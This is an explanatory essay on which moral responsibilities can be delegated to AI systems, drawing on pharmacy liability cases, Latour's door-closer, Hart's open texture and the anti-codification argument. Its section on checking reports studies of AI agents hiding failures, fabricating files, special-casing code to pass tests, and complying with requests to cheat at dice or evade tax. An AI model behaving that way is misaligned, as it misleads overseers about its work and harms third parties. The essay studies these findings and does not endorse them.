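# Which moral responsibilities can be fully delegated to an AI system

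## What is handed over when a responsibility is delegated

To delegate a responsibility is to have someone or something else carry out a duty that was one's own. The delegator is the person or institution that first had the duty. Employers delegate to staff, and ministers to civil servants. People and institutions increasingly delegate to AI systems, which remove illegal posts from social media, sort patients by urgency and check whether companies have followed regulations. How much a delegator can pass to a machine depends on what "responsibility" means, because people use the word for several things, and one may be passed on without the others.

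In a pharmacy, for example, someone has to compare each new prescription with whatever else the patient takes, because some medicines that are safe alone are dangerous together. The Register of Ohio's *Prospective drug utilization review* (2022) requires Ohio pharmacists to review the patient's profile before dispensing any prescription and look for nine kinds of problem, including drug interactions. Software has looked for such problems since at least the early 1990s.

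*Baker v. Arbor Drugs, Inc* (Jansen, 1996), an opinion of the Michigan Court of Appeals, describes an early case that went wrong. Robert Baker took Parnate, an antidepressant that can cause severe complications in combination with certain foods and medicines. In February 1992 he caught a cold, and a doctor prescribed the decongestant Tavist-D. Baker took the prescription to the branch of Arbor Drugs that had supplied his Parnate eleven days earlier. The chain's computer system, Arbortech Plus, detected the interaction, but the pharmacist, Penelope Serafim, never saw the warning, probably because a technician had overridden it. The pharmacy dispensed the medicine with the letter "I" next to the price on the label. Baker took both drugs and had a stroke.

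### Five things called responsibility

The software correctly performed its task, which was to compare the new prescription with the old one. The Bakers still had reason to complain, so responsibility must include more than performing the task.

The authority to decide is a separate thing to hand over. Arbortech Plus had no authority to withhold the Tavist-D, since a person could override its warning. Serafim had that authority but did not know there was a decision to make. Regulators often grant this kind of authority by licence. Under the Iowa Administrative Code's *Prospective drug use review* (2008), a pharmacist could delegate the review of patient records to a registered intern under direct supervision, but not to a staff assistant, regardless of the assistant's skill.

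Answerability means having to explain and justify how a duty was performed. Serafim did this at a deposition, testifying that she knew the two drugs did not mix and would not have filled the prescription had she known about the Parnate. The software's contribution to the explanation was a letter on a label, which a person had to interpret. *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in pharmacy* (2026), from Britain's pharmacy regulator, the General Pharmaceutical Council, lists clinical checks in dispensing among the possible uses of AI but keeps pharmacists "personally accountable". They must be ready to justify their decisions and to show how they exercised professional judgement. Accountability is answerability together with exposure to consequences such as blame, sanction or loss of office.

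Blame is a moral judgment of a person, and causing harm is not enough to justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. If they had no reason to expect this, they caused the explosion but may not be blameworthy. Serafim was in a similar position, although a careful pharmacist might have looked up a regular customer's file anyway, and it is not obvious how much checking a person is still obliged to do once a machine is checking too.

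Liability, finally, is the legal obligation to compensate or to bear a penalty. Baker and his wife sued the doctor, the medical centre and the pharmacy chain, but not Serafim or the technician. Fink (2009), in *Overriding a Computer Alert Leads to Liability*, describes a starker case. A pharmacist received a computer alert about tramadol and methadone but did not counsel the patient about it, and the patient died. There was also evidence that the pharmacist had raised the methadone dose without consulting the physician. The jury assigned 97% of the blame to the pharmacist's employer, a pharmacy chain, 2% to the prescriber and 1% to the patient, and awarded the family $6 million. The chain was appealing when Fink wrote.

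Many scholarly classifications of these senses go back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *What's my role?* (2024) applies Hart's scheme to safety-critical AI and distinguishes role responsibility (the tasks and duties attached to a position), causal responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. Task and authority both fall under Hart's role responsibility, but separating them is useful for machines because software is often given the task without the authority.

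*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) explains how the senses of responsibility depend on each other. Having the role is necessary but not sufficient for liability and for moral accountability, so identifying the person whose duty it was does not settle whether they are liable or accountable. The paper also treats causation as necessary for liability. *What's my role?* instead allows that someone can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally, and the law that makes employers pay for their employees' faults seems to support this view.

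The public also distinguishes between these senses of responsibility, though not as a court would. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI-assisted bail decisions, participants attributed the task, the authority and the obligation more to humans than to AI systems, but attributed blame and liability to both about equally. The study defined liability as a duty to compensate the people harmed, but a program owns nothing with which to compensate them. Attributions of liability were low overall, perhaps because participants also saw this problem.

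### Full delegation

Full delegation means that a system performs a duty with no person deciding or reviewing each case. A pharmacist can fully delegate one part of a duty while keeping another. Ohio requires pharmacists to identify problems by predetermined standards and then, "using professional judgment", take steps to resolve them, such as consulting the prescriber. A pharmacist who treats the absence of a software alert as proof that no drugs interact has fully delegated the task of identifying problems, but still has to resolve any that the software finds.

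Other regulators have left more room for machines. The eCFR's *Prospective drug review*, a federal rule for Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, requires each state to arrange for screening before a pharmacy fills a prescription. The rule assigns the counselling of patients to pharmacists but does not require a person to do the screening. Some of the screening is arithmetic. Dosage is strength multiplied by quantity dispensed and divided by the days' supply, and it is incorrect if it falls outside the daily dosage in the standards. Wisconsin's rules, as published by the Wisconsin Legislature, provide for automated technology to verify the label and the product in the final check before dispensing.

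The question of whether a duty can be delegated combines two others. One is whether a machine can perform the duty unaided, and the other is whether the delegator still owes anything if it can. A machine may be able to perform the duty unaided while the delegator still has obligations, such as choosing the system well, maintaining it and answering for what it does.

In *Baker*, the delegator had a greater legal duty after it brought in the computer than before. Earlier Michigan decisions had held that pharmacists had no duty to monitor their customers' use of medicines, and the trial court dismissed the claims against Arbor Drugs because it found no duty. The appeals court reversed. It held that Arbor Drugs had "voluntarily assumed" a duty to use Arbortech Plus with due care by installing it and advertising it as a protection against harmful interactions. The court sent the case back for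 further proceedings without deciding whether the chain had been careless. Serafim's supervisor had testified that the system was very new, incomplete and still in testing. A delegator could well be responsible for the decision to use such a system, even if every individual check were the computer's responsibility.

Nine years later, Murphy (2005), a judge of the same court, went further when dissenting in *Saukas v Walker Street Pharmacy, Inc*. The dissent argued that pharmacists have a duty to act on dangerously incompatible prescriptions whether or not the pharmacy has promised anything, partly because technology had made the records so easy to monitor. The same reasoning applies to other checks. The easier a machine makes a check, the harder it is to excuse skipping it. The GPhC now expects pharmacy owners to carry out due diligence on AI tools, train staff in their limits and monitor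 the tools in use, duties that did not exist when a pharmacist did the check with a reference book.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation to include the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, so it treats who performs a task and who answers for it as one question. That may suit a specification for software agents that hand tasks to one another, but it does not describe existing practice. Arbor Drugs handed over the checking and kept the accountability, and it would be odd to conclude that the company had delegated nothing. Whether accountability can pass to whoever performs the task is better treated as an open question. The law has already settled it, though, for the duties lawyers call non-delegable, whose holder stays liable even after carefully choosing someone else to perform them.

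### Why a machine is not a colleague

Pharmacists hand duties to each other at every change of shift, and this is uncontroversial. The first pharmacist's responsibility shrinks because another person has taken it on. That colleague can refuse to fill a prescription, as Serafim testified that she would have. If the colleague makes a mistake, the patient can blame them, the regulator can investigate them, and they can apologise and try to put things right.

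Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, describe what is lost when a machine replaces a public official. Accountability works through reward and punishment, so it needs somebody who responds to penalties. People respond to them because they have limited time and don't want to spend it in jail, and because they care about their rank and income. Officials also question instructions and report wrongdoing, and their differing moral outlooks correct one another. Using a single AI product across a whole department could even out those differences.

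AI systems change their behaviour when engineers penalise them during training, and chatbots can refuse requests, which makes them somewhat like human employees. Still, retraining a model is more like repairing a product than disciplining an employee. If a system injures a patient, retraining it protects later patients but does nothing for the one already hurt. If no person can fairly be blamed either, philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

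Much of this depends on what makes an agent morally responsible. Philosophers usually require control, understanding and sensitivity to reasons. Van de Poel and Sand note the common assumption that we cannot be responsible for things beyond our control. The person at the switch lacked understanding. Sensitivity to reasons is the ability to recognise that a fact, such as this customer taking Parnate, counts against doing something, and to act accordingly. Arbortech Plus did something that looked a little like this. Whether that resemblance is enough for moral responsibility, and how closely a system would have to resemble a person to qualify, remains in dispute.

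Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that existing systems fall well short of moral agency. On Semler's account, large language models cannot act intentionally because they have no mental states, and they also lack moral understanding and do not respond to moral reasons. Semler does not require consciousness for moral agency, however, and holds that an AI system could in principle qualify. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes the dominant philosophical accounts as stricter, since they confine moral agency to humans with certain capacities. Participants in that study nevertheless treated the AI they were overseeing as a moral agent. An overseer who makes this mistake may assume that the AI has already weighed the ethical considerations.

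*Intelligent AI Delegation* also says that contemporary agents severely lack the capacity to make moral decisions. The research it cites dates from 2020 and 2023, and AI systems have changed a great deal since. Those changes affect Semler's argument less, because it rests partly on what a mental state is and not only on how well the systems perform.

Semler also concludes that delegating moral decisions to AI is wrong even if the outputs are reliable and accurate, because it turns what should be moral actions into mere behaviour. This argument seems weak for looking up two drugs in a table, but it is stronger for deciding what to do for a patient who appears to need both.

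### The argument from accountability

The simplest argument against letting machines decide appears on a page attributed to IBM training material from 1979: "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". Bonderud (2025) quotes the line on IBM's website, in *AI decision-making*, but the page's origin is poorly documented. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, believes that the image first appeared online in a tweet in February 2017. The person who posted it later reported losing the original in a flood, and IBM's archivist searched for the presentation but could not find it.

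The argument omits a premise it needs, that whoever makes a decision must also be the one who answers for it. Without that premise, a fact about who can be accountable implies nothing about who may decide. Human institutions routinely violate the premise. In Fink's case, the pharmacist decided and the chain paid. Schmitz and Bryson describe the sociologist Max Weber's ideal civil servant as carrying little or no blame for decisions that comply with the rules of the office, because accountability runs up the hierarchy to elected politicians. If a ministry can work this way with clerks, the IBM sentence alone does not show that it cannot do so with programs.

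A defender of the IBM line could reply that the clerk at least faces discipline, and that a superior can answer for a clerk partly because the superior can impose it. There is also a danger that when one person makes a decision and another is supposed to answer for it, nobody will. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, warns that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". Schmitz and Bryson take the danger seriously but deny that AI makes it inevitable. They call structures in which responsibility dissipates "ethics sinks" and trace them to design decisions in both the technology and the institution that deploys it. Their remedy includes clear human lines of accountability and staff who can verify that the system is working. Although there are only two pharmacy cases, they support this view, since neither family had trouble finding a company to sue.

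The argument still supports a weaker demand, that somebody must answer for each decision and be in a position to do so. The second requirement is easy to neglect. The PDA, a British pharmacists' association, tells its members that AI may influence their decisions but cannot take responsibility for them, so the pharmacist remains responsible. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Sarah Townley of Medical Protection welcomed a UK commission's recognition that clinicians risk becoming a "liability sink" when AI goes wrong, and agreed that they should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage. The control condition supports her view, since a pharmacist who sees one alert at a time cannot know how often the software misses a dangerous pair of drugs, while the company that bought the software can find out.

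## Writing a duty into a machine and checking that it is kept

Before a pharmacy chain can measure how often its software misses a dangerous pair of drugs, somebody has to decide what the software should catch. Designers made such decisions long before computers, for much simpler duties. *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (Latour, 1992), an essay on the sociology of technology, discusses the duty to close a door.

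Inscription means building a duty into a device or program so that no one has to choose to perform it each time. For example, at La Halle aux Cuirs, a building in Paris where a group of historians of science worked, heat escaped in winter whenever a visitor left the door open. The occupants could have tried to train every visitor. They could also have hired a porter, which would have left them only one person to discipline, but a porter costs money and may leave the post after two months of perfect service. A mechanical door-closer takes effort mostly to fit. After that, it needs a little oil, and nobody has to remember to shut the door.

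People still have to adapt to the device. A closer with a strong spring slams the door, so regular users learn to walk through quickly and keep their distance from each other, while newcomers get bloody noses. Latour calls the behaviour that a device imposes on people "prescription". A hydraulic closer is gentler because it stores the energy of each visitor's push and releases it slowly, but the push has to be fairly strong. Latour's little nephews and grandmother could not get in unaided, and the door was a nuisance to furniture removers and anyone else with full hands. A porter would have held it for all of them without needing a separate instruction for each. One February the closer stopped working, and somebody put up a notice to say it was on strike and beg people to keep the door closed, but Latour found the door open.

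Latour's other main example is a car that flashed a light and sounded an alarm until the driver put on a seat belt. Latour writes the duty as a line of code, "IF a car is moving, THEN the driver has a seat belt", and describes getting irritated and asking a mechanic to disconnect the sensor. Engineers then produced a belt that straps the driver in when the door closes. Latour credits the good behaviour to the whole combination of driver, car, engineers and police, rather than to the driver or the car alone. That seems a fair account of why drivers wear belts, but it is not much use to someone whose belt jams in a crash and who wants an explanation, which only the people in the combination can give.

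### Turning a duty into instructions

To write a line like Latour's, a designer has to settle when the duty applies, what act it requires, which facts the machine can observe and what the exceptions are. Latour's seat-belt alarm was stricter than the formula about when the duty applies, because it went off before the car moved. The required act is to wear the belt, but a switch in the buckle can detect only that the buckle is closed, so a driver can defeat it by fastening the belt and sitting on it. A legislator might excuse drivers who are reversing or who have a medical certificate. The engineer would then have to find a way for the car to recognise these drivers, or else leave them with the alarm.

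The pharmacy software in *Baker* can be analyzed in the same way. The trigger is a new prescription, and the act is to compare it with the patient's other medicines and warn of dangerous pairs. But the program can compare only the medicines in its records. If Baker had bought the Parnate from another chain, Arbortech Plus would presumably not have warned against the Tavist-D, even though it was working as designed. Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong at this step on a far larger scale when it inferred welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings from annual totals. Exceptions are difficult in pharmacy too. A patient may have taken two interacting drugs safely for years under a specialist's supervision, and if the program warns about them every month, the staff will get used to overriding warnings.

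Some of these design choices are moral ones. Latour points out that a seat belt has to hold firm in a crash but give way when the driver reaches for the radio, and that it must be quick both to fasten and to release. Drug-interaction software requires a similar compromise between warning too often and missing an interaction. A designer sets that balance once for everyone, whereas a pharmacist can adjust it for each patient, and the patients may never hear about the designer's choice. So even under full delegation, a person still decides in advance how much risk is acceptable.

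A device can also enforce an action without ensuring that the duty behind it is kept. Latour describes a Berlin lock for tenants who forgot to lock the front door behind them. A tenant who has unlocked the door can get the key back only by pushing it through to the other side and turning the bolt again. But the tenant can turn the bolt while the door is open, which stops the door from closing and lets anyone walk in. The lock guarantees that the tenant turns the bolt, but not that the tenant fulfills the duty to keep strangers out.

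### Ways of checking

A mechanical check tests whether a duty was kept and gives the same answer no matter who or what runs it. The most demanding kind is a proof, in which a programmer states mathematically what a program must do for every permitted input, and proof-checking software confirms that the code does it, so nobody has to check individual cases. However, the proof covers only what the programmer stated. If it establishes that a pharmacy program warns about every pair of drugs on a list, the program will still miss a dangerous pair that isn't on the list.

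When a program has few enough possible inputs, a tester can try them all. A formulary of 2,000 medicines contains 1,999,000 pairs, and a computer can run each pair through the program and compare the result with a reference table. A computer could also run the roughly 1.3 billion combinations of three, but the tester would need to know the right answer for each, and pharmacologists have not studied most of them. Exhaustive testing is infeasible if the input is a patient's own description of their symptoms.

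The remaining options are to review a sample of cases and infer the rest, or to audit the records later. An audit comes too late for the first people harmed, but it examines what happened, including situations that no tester imagined. It needs records from a source other than the system under audit. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave AI agents tasks with obstacles such as a file that would not download. In one task, the agent running Kimi-k2 left the failure out of its report 97.5% of the time, and the lowest rate, for GPT-4.1, was 27.5%. Some agents created a fake file and reported that the download had succeeded.

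Tests that the system can see have a related weakness, because the system can pass them without keeping the duty. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), researchers gave models coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, because a test contradicted the instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the contradiction in 238 of them. Three other models cheated 264 times and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27% of those cases. According to the paper, a model that reports "all tests pass" after cheating is not strictly lying, because the tests do pass. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested 44 model versions in 2,640 coding episodes and recorded cheating in 1,700. In all but eight of these, the agent wrote a special case into the code instead of tampering with the test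 file. Delegators can make this kind of cheating harder by hiding some of the tests, but they still have to think of tests that check whether the duty is kept.

### Which tasks can be checked

Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists several properties of tasks that help predict which of these checks will work. One is verifiability, which is how easy and inexpensive it is to validate the outcome. Verifiability is high for formally verified code and low for open-ended research. It would also be high for matching an uploaded file against a list of known files. When verifiability is low, the delegator needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive human oversight.

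Reversibility is how far anyone can undo the effects of an action. It determines how much a later audit is worth. If an audit finds that software wrongly removed a post, a moderator can restore it, but a patient who was given the wrong pill cannot return it after swallowing it. An action can also be easy to verify but hard to reverse, such as a bank transfer that is easy to confirm but may be impossible to recover.

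Contextuality is the amount and sensitivity of outside information that a task requires. The paper focuses mainly on the privacy risk of sharing that information with an agent, but contextuality can also make checking harder, because a reviewer who lacks the patient's history may be unable to tell a good decision from a bad one. Subjectivity is the extent to which success depends on preference rather than fact. DeepMind's example is designing a compelling logo. Two reviewers can disagree about a logo without either being wrong, so no mechanical check can settle whether the designer succeeded.

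For work that is hard to check, the paper proposes "contract-first decomposition". A delegator hands over a task only if its outcome can be verified precisely, and otherwise keeps dividing it until the parts match the available checks, such as unit tests or formal proofs. This works quite well for dispensing, where dose, drug interactions and the label can each be checked separately. It works less well for the conversation at the counter, where advice could pass separate tests for accuracy, completeness and reading level and still leave a frightened patient with no idea what to do. The paper partly allows for this, since its method can assign particular sub-tasks to people. The method is best understood as a way to find the parts of a duty that a machine can take over, and it doesn't guarantee that those parts make up the whole duty.

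### What 300 clean cases show

Suppose that a pharmacist reviews 300 of the software's decisions, chosen at random, and finds no errors. How often might the software still be wrong? If its true error rate is *e* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* solves the same equation for small medical trials:

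(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When software makes no errors in a test of *n* cases, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is close to 3/*n* for samples larger than about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 cases the limit is 1%. Software that was wrong 1% of the time would produce 300 clean cases in a row about one time in twenty.

Whether 1% is good enough depends on the duty and the volume. For a chain that fills 100,000 prescriptions a week, it could mean 1,000 errors a week, though 1% is an upper limit and the real rate may be much lower. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases without an error, and a single error among the original 300 would raise the 1% limit to about 1.6%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators use the rule for side effects that never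 appeared in trials, and warns that the rule can make some of them look more common than they are. It also notes that the rule applies to subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 prescriptions were for children, the limit for children is about 10%.

The calculation fails if later cases differ from the sample, for example because new drugs have come onto the market or the chain has opened a branch beside a transplant clinic. An initial batch of reviewed cases, like the one in Utah's pilot of prescription renewals by AI, justifies less review afterwards only if the later cases resemble it. Even small differences can greatly affect what AI agents do. *CheatBench* (2026), a set of tests for whether agents game their tasks, changed one sentence in the instructions for a chess task, and cheating fell sharply. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 45% of the time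 when another agent on its team was honest and 98% of the time when that agent was not. Updates can also change what an agent does, so a clean record for one version is weak evidence about the next. *Criminal Career Patterns* recorded cheating in 32% of episodes for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 and in 88% for V3.2, released that December.

It also fails if the reviewers cannot recognise an error. When a drug is reported to have no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If reviewers notice only a fraction *d* of errors, finding none in *n* cases limits the rate of noticeable errors to 3/*n* and the rate of all errors to 3/(*dn*). After 300 cases with no errors found, reviewers who catch half the errors can vouch for an error rate of at most 2%, and reviewers who catch a tenth can vouch only for at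 most 10%. If they catch none, a larger sample does not help. A delegator can estimate *d* by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers find, but can plant only the kinds of error that somebody already knows how to recognise.

### Rules, goals and the honesty of the delegator

All of these checks depend on the delegator wanting the duty kept. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether handing a task to a machine makes people less inclined to want this. The paper's 13 experiments involved more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

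In the basic experiment, participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported them, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who always reported a 6 earned 60. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other groups had a simple program report for them and differed in how they instructed it.

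| How the participant reported | What the participant had to do | Honest participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In person | Report each roll | about 95% |
| Explicit rules | State which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | about 75% |
| Training examples | Choose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of past reports | about 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

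The results were nearly the same in a second experiment, in which participants could choose whether to delegate and about half did.

Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who moved it a single notch from accuracy, perhaps as a vague compromise, counted as a cheat. This could exaggerate the effect, but the main results held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories, and when they relabelled the dial. The Max Planck Institute adds that between a third and a half of the dishonest participants in the goal condition cheated to the maximum. Full cheating with a dial was therefore at least about as common as cheating of any degree with explicit rules.

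Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by moral cost. To cheat with explicit rules, a participant has to write down that a 1 should become a 6. Someone who turns a dial towards profit gets the same result without stating the lie. Ignorance is a poor alternative explanation, at least for the training examples, because a separate group of participants mostly predicted correctly what each dataset would lead the program to do. In an interview for the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan said that people have a moral compass but that delegating to AI makes it easier to ignore. That is plausible, but it is inferred from behaviour, and when the researchers asked participants about feelings such as guilt, they could not clearly interpret the answers. They also had not expected honesty to fall from 95% to 75% under explicit rules. Something about delegation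 itself seems to loosen people's standards, even when they have to spell out the lie.

The later experiments used ordinary language. In one, 390 people wrote die-roll instructions for a human agent and for a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the share when people set explicit rules, and there was no evidence that people requested more cheating from the chatbot than from the human. GPT-4 complied with 93% of the requests for full cheating. Human agents complied with 42%, even though they earned a bonus for doing what the writer intended.

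In the tax experiment, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. The Red Cross received 35% of the declared amount as tax, so cheating left the charity with less. Here the people writing instructions did intend slightly more cheating with the machine, wanting it to declare 83% of their income on average, against 85% for a human agent. When they wanted to declare nothing, human agents complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 61% of the time. The human agents were no more likely to be completely honest, however. The working paper by Köbis and colleagues reports that both kinds of agent declared the full income in 35% of these cases, while human agents declared part of it in 39% and GPT-4 in only 4%.

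The researchers also added warnings, known as guardrails, to the models' instructions. In the die-roll task, a general reminder about fairness and integrity and a reminder that misreporting the die is dishonest both had little effect on most models, though GPT-4 responded to all the warnings. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 mostly kept cheating until the researchers added an outright prohibition to the user's own message: "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". In the tax task, milder warnings in the same place also worked, except on Llama. This remedy is awkward because a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add the prohibition, so somebody else would have to foresee each form of cheating and forbid it by name. *Intelligent AI Delegation* uses the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without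 moral scrutiny, and lying about dice was well inside that zone for these models.

The researchers ran the guardrail tests in January 2025 on models released in 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated them on the models of 2026. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), a theoretical paper from November, still cites the study as its evidence that the form of delegation matters. The closest newer test of obedience is *I must delete the evidence* (2026), which told 16 models to protect a company's profits and found that 12 followed criminal instructions at least half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the four that resisted, though it had complied with 98% of the requests to cheat at dice. A model's refusal to help with a serious crime is evidently a poor guide to whether it will help with a petty fraud.

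Other recent experiments measure whether models cheat when nobody has asked them to. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did. *CheatBench* found that adding "Don't cheat!" to the task reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and that some newer models cheated more than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on matched tasks. So the compliance figures from 2025 should not be applied to current systems, and a delegator who wants to know how a particular model behaves has to test it.

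The findings about people do not depend on which language model is current, because the first two experiments used simple algorithms. They also give a reason other than accuracy to prefer explicit rules. A delegator who wants the system to do something wrong has to write that into the rules, where an auditor can later read it. If the delegator instead sets a goal such as "maximize profit" and the system finds a dishonest way to reach it, an auditor cannot tell from the instructions whether anyone intended the dishonesty. Köbis and colleagues therefore recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of what the machine will do. Explicit rules are practical when the delegator can list the cases beforehand, as with the six outcomes of a die or a table of drug interactions. Otherwise, the delegator has to give vaguer instructions and can check only the results.

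## Duties that need judgment in each case

Lawmakers can write a duty as a rule or as a standard. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule because it fixes in advance what drivers must do. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard because somebody has to work out what it requires of a particular driver on a particular road in fog. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by whether lawmakers decide what the law requires before people act or courts decide it afterwards.

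Kaplow treats the choice between rules and standards mainly as a question of cost. Someone has to study road accidents before setting a rule such as a good speed limit, but after that drivers can read it off a sign and the police can enforce it with a camera. A standard costs little to write but more to apply, because drivers have to guess what a court would call careful and the court has to investigate each accident. Rules therefore suit conduct that recurs constantly in much the same form, while standards suit rare or varied conduct. If software could apply standards cheaply and predictably, lawmakers would have less reason to write rules.

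Kaplow separates how crude a law is from when its content is decided. A rule can contain thousands of exceptions, though people often complain that rules are crude, and a court can apply a standard crudely. A reference table covering two million pairs of drugs is a very detailed rule. Computers can follow rules far too long for a person to remember, so if every standard were a rule that nobody had found time to write, machines could eventually take over all these duties.

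### Why rules run out

H. L. A. Hart thought that legislators could not settle every case in advance, even with more time. His example, from a 1958 article, was a rule forbidding vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called this feature of rules "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961) and gave two reasons for it. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided how to weigh competing aims in the cases they did not foresee. If they never thought about a child's electric car, for example, they never decided how to weigh the child's fun against other people's quiet. A longer definition of "vehicle" would not help, because they would still not have made that decision.

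Lon Fuller, replying to Hart the same year, imagined local patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is doubtful that the rule against vehicles in the park forbids the memorial. Applying the rule seems to require some idea of its purpose, even in easy cases.

Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws sometimes give the wrong result because they are general, through no fault of the legislator. A judge should then decide as the legislator would have if present. Aristotle called this equity and compared it to the lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone.

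The park authority might write a second rule defining a vehicle as, for example, "anything with a motor that can carry a person". But somebody still has to decide whether a toy that can carry a toddler qualifies, and a third rule would raise the same problem. Kant used this regress in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) to argue that judgment is a talent that people can practise but cannot learn from rules. A doctor or a judge may know all the rules of the profession and still misapply them.

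A thermostat can apply a rule without judgment because an engineer has already decided that the temperature at one spot on the wall will stand for the temperature of the room, so it is not a counterexample to the regress. That decision is easy and rarely matters, but deciding what counts as "reasonable care" is most of the work of applying that standard.

John McDowell extended the point from law to character in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He argued that a kind person knows more about kindness than any code they could write. However carefully they wrote it, there would be cases where applying it mechanically would seem wrong to them.

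### The anti-codification argument

These ideas combine into an argument against delegating some duties to machines:

1. Some duties turn on features of a case that nobody can list beforehand.
2. A program acts only on features that somebody has listed beforehand.
3. So a program cannot perform those duties.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, apply a version of it to autonomous weapons, which would choose their own targets. Soldiers must decide whether a particular attack is justified, and on this view no set of instructions could capture how a good soldier decides. One can accept the argument without rejecting moral theory. John Stuart Mill thought every ethical creed has to leave some latitude for particular circumstances, and the rule-consequentialist Brad Hooker accepts that seeing whether a rule applies can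 take sensitivity and imagination.

Purves and colleagues raise a separate objection that would apply even if an autonomous weapon always picked the right target. They think that whoever decides to kill should do so for the right reasons, and that a machine has no reasons of its own. They compare the weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by moral considerations. Most people would be uneasy about a policy of sending such soldiers to war, however well they performed. Purves and colleagues concede that this objection can be outweighed, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than people do.

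The comparison is persuasive for killing but hard to extend to most duties that institutions hand to software. Someone appealing against a parking fine wants the right decision and probably does not mind whether the official was motivated by love of justice or fear of a supervisor. An apology is different because the reason behind it is much of what the injured person wants, and some duties tied to a particular person may be similar. For other duties, the argument has to depend on the claim that machines will get cases wrong.

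### What language models change

The premise that programs act only on listed features fits early ethics software. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, a program that learned from a professional medical ethicist. The ethicist considered scenarios such as a patient refusing treatment, scored each possible response on four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice) and said which response was right. MedEthEx then inferred a procedure that reproduced all of these answers and could be applied to new cases. If a case depended on something outside the four duties, such as a promise the doctor had made, the program could not take it into account unless somebody adjusted one of the scores to reflect it. The ethicist had also done much of the judging already by deciding how strongly each duty bore on each response.

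Developers train a language model instead of giving it a list like this. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and the model can then respond to features of a case that no developer had in mind. When a current model is given the park rule and a description of Fuller's truck, its answer can include the point that a truck on a pedestal makes no noise and won't run anyone over. The argument therefore fails for language models, because its premise is false of them.

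A defender could answer that an AI model's billions of numbers are a list and its calculation is a very long rule. That is true in a sense, but the premise about duties would then have to be that no finite mechanism could respond to the relevant features, and a human brain may well be a finite mechanism. Hart and McDowell showed only that people cannot fully state what they know, which leaves open whether a machine could learn it from examples.

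Generalists, who think that moral principles can be stated, dispute this argument. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that people learn a word like "cruel" from a limited number of examples and then largely agree about new ones, so they must have picked up a pattern that a principle could describe. In *Principled Ethics* (2006), Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defend hedged principles, roughly of the form "this fact counts in favour unless some other fact defeats it".

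Language models are some evidence for generalism, since it is hard to see how a model could learn to apply "cruel" if there were no pattern to learn. But writing down that pattern might take billions of numbers. A hedged principle is short enough to read, but a program cannot use it unless it can already recognise the facts that defeat it. So even if generalism is true, an auditor may have no text to check the machine against.

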